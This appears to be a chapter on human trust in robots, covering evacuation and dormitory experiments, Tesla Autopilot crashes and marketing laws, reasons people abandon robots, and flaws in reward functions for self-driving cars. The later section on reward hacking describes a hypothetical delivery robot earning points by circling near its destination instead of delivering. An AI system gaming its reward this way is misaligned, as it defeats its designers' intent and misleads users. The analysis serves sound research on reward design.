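Experiments in virtual buildings produced a different result. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) describes studies in which people recruited online looked for the exit from a maze and chose whether to have a robot guide them. In a simulated emergency, where their character would survive only by getting out in time, one failure by the robot halved the share who chose to follow it in the next round. These participants also knew they were in an experiment, so deference to researchers does not always make people follow a robot that has failed. However, they were safe at home, without smoke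 or an alarm to make them hurry.

An earlier version of the maze shows why following a robot is a poor measure of trust. Instead of an emergency, it offered participants a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. After a bad experience, people tended to report that they had lost trust in the robot, but the share who followed it fell by only 30%. In their comments, those who no longer trusted the robot said they kept using it because they thought poor guidance was better than none, though an observer who saw only their choices would have called this overtrust.

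Later work with physical robots repeated the main finding. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a farther, less familiar exit. Of the 112 participants across several conditions, about 95% followed it. The study came from the same line of research as the original, so it does not show whether another laboratory would find the same.

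*Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, a 2021 review by Wagner, describes a contrasting result from outside his group. In a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues, a robot influenced only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. Wagner knew of no other test of a physical evacuation robot with human subjects outside his own group's research. The two groups' set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but the low figure suggests that people do not follow robots in every evacuation. Wagner also warns that researchers cannot assume laboratory results will hold in a real emergency, where people are tense and may react without thinking about how well the robot performs.

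Holbrook and colleagues designed a virtual-reality study to address the objection more directly. A robot first shows the participant round a university building, then reminds them that they may go anywhere and lets them explore for two minutes. It also explains that they can use any visible exit. In a second building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors before a gunman attacks. It then gives a series of bad recommendations, finally trying to lead the participant to a distant exit near the gunman and away from closer exits that other characters are using to escape. In a comparison condition, the robot switches itself off, which shows what people do without its advice. This design makes it less likely that participants follow the robot only because they think the simulation requires it, though they still know that they cannot be shot.

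### A robot at the dormitory door

Booth and colleagues avoided the problem by testing people who did not know they were in an experiment. In March 2016 they placed a small wheeled robot at the swipe-card doors of two Harvard dormitories. As someone approached, the robot asked them to let it in. The participants had no prior contact with the researchers. Less than a week before the study, students had received an email warning them about thieves who followed residents inside, and signs at the doors gave similar warnings.

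The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people, who arrived alone or in groups. In some trials the robot stood inside and asked to leave. In others it carried a box of cookies, displayed the name of an invented delivery company, Robot Grub, and added that it was making a delivery.

| Robot and request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asking to leave | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
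| Plain robot asking to enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Delivery robot asking to enter | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

The disguise made the clearest difference. About a fifth of individuals let in the plain robot, while three-quarters let in the delivery robot, a gap very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.001). Many people who met the plain robot said they could not work out its purpose, whereas almost everyone who met the delivery robot thought it was delivering cookies.

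Groups were also much more likely than individuals to let the plain robot in. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups felt reassured by company or kept their doubts to themselves. The researchers had expected people to be more willing to let the robot out than in, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only 26 individuals in the two conditions, the study could have missed a real difference.

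In 15 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it. This is weak evidence that people ignore danger. Some of the remarks came in interviews afterwards, when the researchers asked about concerns, so a few participants may have thought of a bomb only after opening the door. The link between mentioning a bomb and helping was also not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

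Nobody in the dormitory study had met an experimenter, so trust in experimenters is largely ruled out as an explanation. But Booth and colleagues counted every successful entry as overtrust, whatever the person's reason. One participant admitted that she had let the robot in only to share the video on Snapchat, and others may have thought it rude to leave it outside. The researchers also didn't test whether people would let in a human stranger who asked. They cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, so people may trust robots no more than they trust one another.

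Unlike the evacuation study, this one concerned the robot's aims. People didn't doubt that the robot could get through a door, but they had to judge what it would do inside, and they relied on a box of cookies to do so. An honest account of its aims would have helped them, but a reward function could not have provided one, because the robot had none. A hidden operator was steering it and choosing its words. Even with an autonomous robot, a student at the door would need some way to check that the function displayed was the one in use, since an attacker who can invent a delivery company can also invent a list of weights.

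### Driver assistance

The most serious evidence of overtrust outside the laboratory comes from driver-assistance systems, which steer the car and control its speed but require the driver to watch the road and take over when necessary.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S using its Autopilot system drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. In its 2017 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash on the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. It added that Autopilot's design had allowed the car driver to disengage from driving for long periods.

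People may rely too much on a system even when they know its weaknesses. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a highway barrier, killing its driver. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that he had not reacted because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on Autopilot. Yet he had told people close to him that the car had previously veered at the same place, so his mental model of the system included the fault.

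The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role, and described a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls on driver attention, but the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether those controls were adequate.

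Surveys suggest how common such expectations are. In 2019 the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the US asked about 2,000 drivers what they thought was safe with systems they knew only by name. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", while no more than a third thought so for any of the other four names. In the institute's 2022 survey of regular users, 53% of those with General Motors' Super Cruise, 42% of those with Autopilot and 12% of those with Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. The first survey is better evidence of a name's effect, because users in the second had chosen their cars and the systems differ. Super Cruise, for example, allows hands-free driving on some roads.

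These are mostly mistakes about the system's competence. The driver in Williston needed to know that his car might fail to respond to a lorry crossing his path, and that he had to keep watching the road. He could not have learned either from the car's reward function. He might have learned how the car weighed speed against safety, but he did not need to know that, because no sensible weighting favours driving into a lorry.

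In early 2022, Tesla recalled a test version of its more advanced software because it could roll slowly through some junctions with stop signs when no other road users were nearby. The car did what its designers intended, but the regulator objected to the trade-off they had chosen. A driver who knew that the software prioritised a smooth passage over a complete stop could have predicted this behaviour before reaching the first junction. Reward transparency is well suited to cases like this, but official reports on fatal crashes mostly concern other problems.

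Courts have had to decide how much manufacturers are to blame for misuse. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida, that killed a woman and badly injured her companion. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault. The jury ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

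### Laws on misleading names and marketing

Legislators can regulate names that may inflate people's expectations of a car before they have driven it. Since January 2023, California has forbidden manufacturers and dealers to name or market a partial driving-automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had begun its own action against Tesla in 2022 under older advertising rules, accusing the company of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that it told drivers to stay attentive. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the marketing was misleading. It put a suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence on hold and gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its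 licence to sell cars. In February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

Such rules correct a driver's beliefs about the software's competence when she buys the car. They have less effect once she has driven thousands of uneventful miles. At that point, a system that checks where she is looking may do more good than a new name. The rules also don't require a company to explain the trade-offs its software makes.

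The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to reserve certain terms for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence for a business to use them in marketing other vehicles. A separate offence covers any marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself safely without a person monitoring it. The Act became law in May 2024, but much of it depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government opened a consultation on which terms to protect, and said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

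## How undertrust leads to disuse

Undertrust leaves fewer records than overtrust, because investigators study crashes in which drivers relied too much on their cars, but nobody investigates when an owner stops using a robot. Undertrust often begins when a robot fails or does something its user did not expect. The user then trusts it less and starts to check its work, take over from it or avoid it, and may eventually stop using it.

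A robot can surprise people without failing. A receptionist who is used to seeing the w = 4 delivery robot avoid people may think it is broken and switch it off when it drives through the crowd rather than take the 60-second detour. Reward transparency can prevent this kind of disuse, but it helps much less when a robot keeps dropping parcels.

### How success and failure change trust

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tracked trust through a planned series of successes and failures. Thirty Virginia Tech students each worked with a four-legged robot that carried an arm, a screen and a speaker. In one task, the student built a small wall of foam bricks and sent the robot to fetch the missing ones. In the other, the robot went to the storage area and reported how many bricks were left.

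In each task the robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, as the researchers had arranged. After failing, it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100 after each event. Their average rating was 65.3 at the start, when they had only read a short description of the robot.

| Moment | Average trust, fetching bricks | Average trust, counting bricks |
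|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

In the fetching task, the success raised trust by 11.2 points and the failure lowered it by 19.5. After the apology, trust rose by 8.6 points, or 44% of the loss, compared with 38% in the counting task. But every student received the apology, so nobody knows how much trust would have returned without it.

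The apology improved the students' view of the robot's manner more than their view of its competence. In the fetching task, ratings of qualities such as friendliness rose to the high 70s after the apology. Ratings of qualities such as reliability had dropped to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. The students had good reason to make this distinction, because an apology is no evidence that the robot will find the right brick next time. Regaining trust through friendliness alone could turn undertrust into overtrust.

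After the first failure, 90% of the students said they would give the robot another similar task. After the second, 63% did. Those who refused often said that the robot had made two errors in two simple tasks, which is a fair reason to refuse. The experiment shows that failures reduce trust, but not that they reduce it too much. It involved foam bricks and university students, most of whom had or were working toward advanced degrees, so construction workers with deadlines might be less forgiving.

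Naderi and colleagues also compared the five students with the most favourable attitudes to robots and the five with the least favourable. In the fetching task, the apology lowered trust further among the sceptics. Several of them said that on a noisy building site, under time pressure, they would rather have immediate action than an apology. They also preferred a clear explanation to a scripted apology. Groups of five are too small to establish a difference, but the remarks suggest that some people want to know why a robot failed before they use it again.

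A robot can also lose trust by seeming to work against its user. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics*, Jelínek and Fischer (2023) had people play a guessing game with a small humanoid robot that mimed or described words. Participants could lose a chocolate if they guessed wrongly. Partway through, the robot broke their agreement, for instance by being mean or suddenly playing against its partner. Participants' trust in its morals fell significantly (p = 0.003), but the change in their trust in its performance was not significant (p = 0.07). Trust rose again after the robot apologised and then cooperated.

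These results fit the distinction between aims and competence, since a person may think a robot capable and still not want its help. But the results are tentative. Technical problems forced the researchers to discard 10 of 24 participants, and with only 14 left, they could easily have missed a real drop in performance trust. All participants also went through the stages in the same order, and a hidden operator controlled the robot.

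### Abandoning an algorithm after an error

Research on forecasting gives a clearer case of people trusting a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Participants chose whether to stake a reward on the algorithm's future predictions or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely than those who had not to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it beat the human.

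Dietvorst and colleagues' study is better evidence of undertrust than the brick experiment because its participants could compare the two forecasters and gave up the better one for the worse one. Someone who stops using an imperfect machine may be right if the alternative is better.

The same researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. People were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A robot's user might likewise tolerate some odd routes if she could adjust how far it detours to avoid people, though a result about forecasts may not carry over to a robot moving through a lobby.

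Later reviews are more encouraging. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines studies that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. According to MIT Sloan, it covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than a person and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in predicting sales. They tended to prefer the human when either condition was missing, and both could easily be missing for a care robot.

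*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research with 76,142 participants, reports a small average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to AI would be less favourable than a randomly chosen response to the alternative about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no aversion. The analysis also suggests that resistance varies with context, changes quickly and often depends on how researchers measure it.

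Both reviews cover attitudes to AI in general. They weaken the claim that people simply dislike algorithms, but don't overturn the narrower finding that people judge an algorithm more harshly than a person for the same error.

### Why disuse can perpetuate itself

A person who stops using a robot stops seeing how well it works, which can keep even a sensible user from going back to it. Suppose, as before, that relying on the robot is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time. The user starts out as confident as if she had seen it succeed in 14 of 15 attempts, or 93%.

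If the robot fails on her first use, her tally falls to 14 in 16, or 87.5%, and she stops using it. A success would have raised it only to 15 in 16, or 93.75%. People with high expectations should therefore lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success. This is another reason not to treat the sharp drops in Naderi and colleagues' experiment as proof of undertrust.

Suppose the robot actually succeeds 97% of the time. It still has an 11% chance of failing at least once in her first four uses, and a failure that early takes her estimate below 90%. About one user in nine would therefore give up on a good robot, despite reasoning correctly from what she saw. She would probably change her mind if she kept using it, but she has no reason to.

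Overtrust tends to correct itself more easily than undertrust, at least when failures are frequent and visible. Someone who relies on a robot that succeeds 70% of the time will see it fail about three times in ten. A user who has stopped relying on the robot needs evidence that does not require her to take the same risk again. She might watch a colleague use it, or try it on jobs where a failure would do little harm.

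Explaining a robot's aims can help a user who has stopped using it, but only if she stopped because she misunderstood those aims. The receptionist who switched off the delivery robot could learn about the 60-second detour without turning it back on. The same explanation wouldn't tell the user whose robot dropped a parcel whether it can carry parcels reliably.

### Why people stop using robots at home

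Home studies show that people often stop using robots for reasons other than lost trust. De Graaf, Ben Allouch and Van Dijk (2017), in *Why Do They Refuse to Use My Robot?*, placed 70 robots in people's homes for six months and used questionnaires and interviews to find out why some people refused or stopped using the robots. They concluded that a robot must be enjoyable and easy to use for people to adopt it, and useful for them to keep using it.

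The robot was a 30-centimetre plastic rabbit called Karotz, which could read out news and weather forecasts, play the radio and give reminders. *A phased framework for long-term user acceptance of interactive technology* (2017), by the same researchers, reports on the interviews. Early on, people struggled with applications that did not work, and one man's robot made noise at night until he learned how to silence it. Many compared it with the phones and tablets they already owned. One student still taking part after six months said it had become more like a toy and grew boring once she had tried most of its programs.

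The researchers interviewed 21 people before the robot arrived, 18 two weeks later, 13 after two months and 7 after six months. The decline suggests that interest can fade quickly, although people may also have left the study for reasons unrelated to the robot.

It also complicates the evidence that more use leads to better opinions. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016), by the same team, reports that users' ratings fell at first and rose after longer use. The paper links the rise to the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like new things more as they become familiar. If so, anyone who gave up during the early dip missed the recovery, as the self-perpetuating account predicts.

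Ratings can also rise because unhappy people leave. If five users rate a robot at 8 and five rate it at 4, the average is 6. If the second five drop out, the average rises to 8 without anyone changing their mind. In the interview study, de Graaf and colleagues noted that the remaining participants were more positive about the robot's benefits after those who rejected it had left. The ratings therefore give only weak support to the idea that people who quit would have grown to like the robot if they had kept using it.

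Some people decide much sooner. *Perceptions and experiences of Korean American older adults with companion robots* reports that six of the 41 people who received a free Hyodol robot returned it within a week. The University of Amsterdam (2022) describes research by De Jong in which a lack of motivation and competition from other toys and devices partly explained why children did not use a robot at home.

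*The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence. It reviews 39 studies of care robots in real homes and records what encouraged or discouraged their use. The table lists six of the obstacles it found. The table's last column is an inference from what a reward function contains, which the reviewers did not test.

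| Obstacle | Studies reporting it, of 39 | Could knowing the reward function help? |
|---|---|---|
| Poor performance | 23 | Rarely, because the robot needs to work better |
| A mismatch with expectations | 20 | Sometimes, if the user misunderstood its aims |
| Difficulty of use | 16 | Rarely |
| A feeling that the robot is for other people | 11 | Only if the user has mistaken what it is for |
| Lack of usefulness | 9 | Only if the user has mistaken what it is for |
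| Privacy concerns | 7 | Rarely, because it does not show where recordings go |

Some robots performed poorly because they misheard speech, lost their internet connection or could not get past carpets, cables and doorsteps. Many of the mismatched expectations probably also concerned competence, since Karaosmanoglu and colleagues warn that a lifelike appearance can lead people to expect human-level intelligence or emotional understanding. People with more technical skill sometimes expected more of the robot and so noticed its flaws more often.

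The counts are of studies that mentioned an obstacle, so they don't measure how many people it deterred. Most of the studies had fewer than 20 participants, and the robots were designed mainly for care and companionship. Studies in warehouses or hospital corridors might find different obstacles, with more complaints about who gives way to whom. Two of the 39 studies reported that predictable navigation encouraged use, and reward transparency could contribute to that predictability.

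### When refusing a robot is reasonable

Disuse is unwarranted when a person declines a robot she would accept if she understood it correctly, because a false belief is keeping her from something she would want. If she would still decline it with a correct understanding, her refusal is sound.

The most obvious reason people refuse to use a robot is that it is unreliable. If a robot mishears half of an older man's requests and he stops talking to it, he has judged its competence accurately. Its reward function may give great weight to helping him, but that is of little use if the robot can't reliably recognize what he asks for. He should reconsider if the manufacturer fixes the speech recognition, and someone should tell him about the fix, since he won't discover it if he no longer talks to the robot.

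Others see no use for the robot. In 11 of the studies that Karaosmanoglu and colleagues reviewed, participants thought such robots might help other people but not them. Some said the robots were for the old, the lonely or the isolated. These participants could be wrong, especially if embarrassment keeps them from admitting that they need help, but they could also be right. A woman with a dog and friends nearby may understand what a robotic companion offers and still prefer her dog. Similarly, a child who would rather play with another toy has not misjudged the robot.

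A robot that works well can still intrude on its user's privacy. Privacy worries appeared in seven of the reviewed studies, and many home robots carry cameras and microphones. A user may understand that the robot earns reward for noticing when she falls and still not want a camera in her bedroom. She also needs to know who can see the pictures and how long they keep them, which depends on the company and its software, and she may refuse the camera even if the answers are good.

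Finally, someone may reject the robot's aims. Suppose a care robot's reward function gives more weight to keeping its owner from falling than to letting her do things for herself, so it urges her to sit down whenever she starts to cook. If she thought the robot was faulty, an explanation would correct her, but it might also make her more certain that she does not want it. Reward transparency would still have worked, because she could now base her refusal on the robot's actual aims. She might accept the robot if she could change the weights, because that would change the aims she objects to.

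Adoption is a poor measure of whether an explanation succeeded. If a company explains its robot honestly and sales fall, the explanation may have frightened people needlessly, or it may have helped them see that the robot was not for them. Usage logs can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to check whether people can predict what the robot will do and ask why they declined it.

### Bystanders and cautious vehicles

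A driver following an automated car cannot choose whether to use it, but she must still predict what it will do. If its reward function puts a high weight on avoiding collisions, the car may stop for a pedestrian who is only standing near the kerb, and a following driver who expects it to continue may run into it. She has misjudged the car's aims, since it is able to drive on but gives priority to avoiding collisions.

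California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report their collisions. A large share of the reported collisions have been rear-end collisions, usually with another driver hitting the automated car. The cars' caution could be surprising other drivers, but the reports are only weak evidence of this.

One problem is that hits from behind can make up a larger share of automated cars' collisions without happening more often. If ordinary cars have four collisions per million miles and automated cars have two, and one in each case is a hit from behind by another driver, the share doubles from 25% to 50%. Following drivers still hit both kinds of car equally often, and the share is higher only because automated cars have fewer collisions of other kinds.

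The comparison has other confounds. Test vehicles often drive in busy cities, where traffic stops frequently and rear-end collisions are common. Companies must report minor bumps that ordinary drivers might settle between themselves. A distracted driver might have hit any car that stopped in front of her. And an automated car that brakes for a shadow has made a perception error, which an observer could mistake for caution. A better test would compare rear-end collisions per mile on the same roads, under the same reporting rules, and check how hard the front car braked and why.

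Undertrust among pedestrians is even harder to detect from collision reports. Someone who waits at a crossing because she doubts that an automated car will stop loses a few seconds, and nobody files a report. If she learns that such cars nearly always give way, she may start to overtrust them and step out without looking.

Explanations written for a car's owner do not reach other road users. A passenger can read about the car's priorities before a trip, but the driver behind can judge it only by its movements, its lights and perhaps a sign. Developers can make the car easier to predict by including sudden braking among its reward features, as long as this does not discourage it from braking hard when someone is in danger.

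## Why developers need to understand the rewards they build

A company can only tell passengers and other drivers what a car prioritises if its engineers know. Engineers can be wrong about this even though they wrote the reward function or chose the data that trained it. Experts often misread reward functions they wrote themselves, and a learned reward function can fit all its training data and still reward behaviour nobody intended. If the developers misunderstand the reward function, even their honest explanation will lead users to expect the wrong behaviour.

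### Reward functions that favour a crash

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) devised eight checks for finding mistakes in a reward function, most of which an engineer can run before training. They applied the checks to 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined 10 of them in detail, usually with help from their authors.

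One check compares two drives that anyone would rank the same way. In the first, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the second, it stays parked. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison, and seven of those gave the crash a higher score. (One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody.)

The reward function published with CARLA, an open driving simulator, shows how this can happen. Over a whole drive, it adds up to:

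score = 1 × (metres of progress) + 0.05 × (gain in speed in km/h) − 0.00002 × (collision damage) − 2 × (overlap with the pavement) − 2 × (overlap with the other lane)

Damage and overlap each run from 0 to 1. Suppose a car reaches 60 km/h on a 1 km route and wrecks itself in the other lane after 500 metres. It scores 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. A parked car scores 0, and a successful drive scores 1,003. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. An engineer would have to add up a whole drive to see the mistake, because the function includes a collision penalty and so might seem to cover safety.

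A function can rank these two drives correctly and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

score(parked) = p × score(success) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

One paper's reward function for crossing junctions gives −10 for a collision, +1 for reaching the other side and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A crash scores −10.1, a car that never moves scores −1 and a successful crossing scores 0.8. Driving therefore scores better on average than staying still if the chance of a successful crossing is above 9.1/10.9, or 0.83, even though the car would crash on almost one attempt in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that allows a crash every 110 metres. The strictest of the nine functions allowed a crash about every kilometre. None required safer driving than the researchers'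 rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the US.

The same formula shows that weights are hard to judge by eye. On a 1 km route, CARLA's collision penalty would have to be about 100 million points before staying parked scored higher, on average, than driving at a rate of one crash per 100,000 km.

| Question the check asks | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the function reward methods as well as outcomes? | Clearly so in 13 of 19 papers |
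| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 functions preferred the crash |
| Does it accept a reasonable level of risk? | None of 9 did |
| Does it contain a loophole that a robot can learn? | No catastrophic ones, but a racing car learned to hug the middle of the track |
| Does it leave out an outcome that matters? | No count, but passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count one outcome twice? | No count, but separate penalties for collisions and repairs would overlap |
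| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Yes, in all 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Did the paper describe the whole problem? | Only 1 of 10 did so thoroughly |

Designers may have a reason to keep collision penalties low, since a car penalized heavily for every crash early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting from a better policy, or raising the penalty to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward function would still match what the designers want. The papers also report research, mostly in simulators, so they are weak evidence about the cars that companies put on the road.

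### Hints, loopholes and simplifications

Engineers often speed up a robot's learning by rewarding behaviour that usually helps, such as staying near the middle of the lane. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong because the robot optimises for the added rewards as well as the goal. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policies unchanged. Of the papers Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaped rewards, and none of those discussed such a guarantee.

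Shaping also makes it harder to explain a robot's behavior accurately. The engineers may sincerely say that their car isn't designed to avoid changing lanes, because they added the penalty for lane changes only to speed up training. But the car will still avoid them. An accurate explanation therefore has to include the parts of the reward function that its designers consider temporary training aids.

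Reward hacking, or specification gaming, is when a robot scores highly by doing something its designers did not want. DeepMind (2020) attributes it to a mistake in specifying the task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. For example, a delivery robot might earn 1 point for every metre it moves towards its destination and lose nothing for moving away. A normal 40-metre delivery earns 40 points. The robot can earn another 5 points per lap by driving back and forth over the last 5 metres, without ever delivering the parcel. Someone who understood the reward function could predict this, but its designer may have read the function as "get to the destination".

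*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a theoretical paper, argues that keeping reward functions simple is not enough to avoid such surprises. Seemingly natural simplifications often fail to rule out hacking, and a stand-in for the true reward must meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. A developer who deletes minor terms to make a function easier to explain may therefore change what the robot does. It is safer to give users a simplified description and leave the robot's function unchanged, though the description may be wrong in some situations.

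A reward function can also work everywhere its designer tested it and fail somewhere new. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, whose robot scores the ground using software that recognises types of terrain. The robot then encounters lava, which is new to the software. The software classifies the lava more or less at random, so the reward for crossing it is arbitrary and the robot may drive into it. Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it, but an explanation based on the terrains she considered would not have revealed the danger.

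### Thirty experts and four numbers

Published papers show finished reward functions, but not how their designers thought about them. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues therefore watched 30 people design one. The participants, most of them doctoral students, came from four US universities and had used, studied or researched reinforcement learning.

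Participants had an hour to train a simulated agent on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had 200 steps and was supposed to avoid being hungry for as many of them as possible. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and on each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function made of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They could have chosen a correct reward function from the start by giving 1 whenever the agent was fed and 0 otherwise.

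More than half of the experts (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. For at least one placement of the food and water, an agent that followed their function perfectly would do worse than one that followed the correct answer. But 83% of the functions worked when the food and water were close together, so a designer who tested only such a layout could easily have missed the problem.

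One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best and gave it a reward of 1. The participant gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 to being fed but thirsty, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. The best policy under these rewards was to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look like a sensible ranking of how good each moment is.

A rough calculation shows why. An agent that keeps drinking averages at least 0.17 per step because it is free of thirst on at least nine steps in ten. If the food is nine steps away, the agent earns 2.7 on the way there and about 10 from eating until it gets thirsty, then loses 9 on the walk back. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, and many trips earn less because the agent gets thirsty before it arrives. If the food is only three steps away, the trip averages 0.49 per step, so it is worth making.

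The participant had judged each situation separately, but the agent maximises the total reward over time. Of the experts, 83% described their numbers as judgements of separate situations, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. Booth and colleagues identify judging situations separately as the main cause of the faulty functions. Checking that CARLA's function has a collision penalty, without adding up the rewards over a whole drive, is the same mistake. Users might well make it too if a developer gave them a list of weights.

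### Why tuning to one algorithm misleads

Most reward designers work by trial and error, training a robot, watching it and adjusting the numbers in the reward function until it does well. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest one this way. But a change to the numbers can improve behaviour either by describing the goal better or by helping one particular algorithm learn, and a designer who sees only the improvement can't tell which has happened.

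Booth and colleagues tested this by training different algorithms on the same reward functions. They scored each agent by the number of steps it spent fed during all of its training, out of a possible million. One reward function scored 232,055 on average with the DDQN algorithm but only 107 with A2C. The gap was smaller when they repeated the test 30 times, but remained statistically significant. In most comparisons between algorithms, a function's rank with one was nearly unrelated to its rank with the other.

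The experts made this mistake too. Twenty-two of them had tried several functions and submitted one that worked in at least the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had dropped a function that did much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. One expert dropped a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favor of one that scored 1,031.

The weights in a tuned reward function may not reflect anybody's priorities. A designer might have set a large penalty because they think the outcome is terrible, or because one algorithm learned faster with it. If a company retrains its robot with a better algorithm and the same reward function, the robot's behaviour may change even though nobody has changed their mind about what it should do.

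The study used a single toy task, and an engineer with months to spend would probably catch some of these mistakes. But engineers rarely have a task with only four numbers and a known correct answer.

### Why several reward functions fit the same demonstrations

Learning the reward function from people saves developers from choosing its numbers by hand, but makes it less clear what the function means. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, give the example of an automated car that learns from human drivers. In its data, drivers always stop for a person crossing the road with dogs, but no dog ever crosses alone.

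At least four reward functions fit this data. The car might learn to stop for people and ignore dogs, to stop only for people who have dogs with them, to stop for people or dogs, or to stop for any object, including a plastic bag. The drivers meant for it to stop for people or dogs. A car that learned to stop only for people with dogs would look safe around dogs as long as people accompanied them, but might not stop for a stray.

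An invented example shows why the data cannot settle the matter. Suppose driving on past a person with a dog should score −10, and the function adds one weight for the person and another for the dog.

| Weight on a person | Weight on a dog | Driving on past both | Driving on past a dog alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| −5 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| −12 | +2 | −10 | +2 |

The demonstrations determine only the sum of the weights. The last function rewards the car for driving on past a lone dog, yet it fits the data as well as the others. More recordings from the same streets would not help, because they would contain the same combination. In experiments by Mahmud and colleagues, which compared pairs of routes, accuracy in new situations stopped improving after 128 examples for simple weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks.

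Demonstrations can also be ambiguous because people can't attend to everything. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone guiding a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from a laptop varies. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to show that she does. The paper's model multiplies each feature's weight by the person's attention to it, and only the product affects what she does. A weight of 8 with an attention of 0.1 therefore produces the same demonstrations as a weight of 0.8 with full attention.

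### Explaining a candidate and rejecting it

Mahmud and colleagues propose to find such mistakes by making the system explain what it has learned. Their method starts with a set of trajectories that people have ranked in pairs. The algorithm works out how probable each reward function is given those rankings and picks the most probable one as its candidate. It then repeats four steps:

1. **Explain.** A human tester picks a situation from the training data, such as the person crossing with two dogs. The system reports the reward there and how much each feature contributed to it.
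2. **Test.** The tester checks whether the reasons are right. If the candidate stops only for people with dogs, the explanation gives the dogs themselves a low weight.
3. **Reject.** The tester refuses the candidate. She can supply the correct contributions herself, or look at an explanation from another plausible reward function and say which of the two is closer to what she wants.
4. **Revise.** The algorithm rules out reward functions that conflict with her answers, picks the most probable of the rest and starts again. It stops when a candidate passes every test.

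This method can reveal a mistake about an unfamiliar scene through a familiar one. The tester needs to notice only that the car is stopping for the wrong reason, without having to think of a stray dog.

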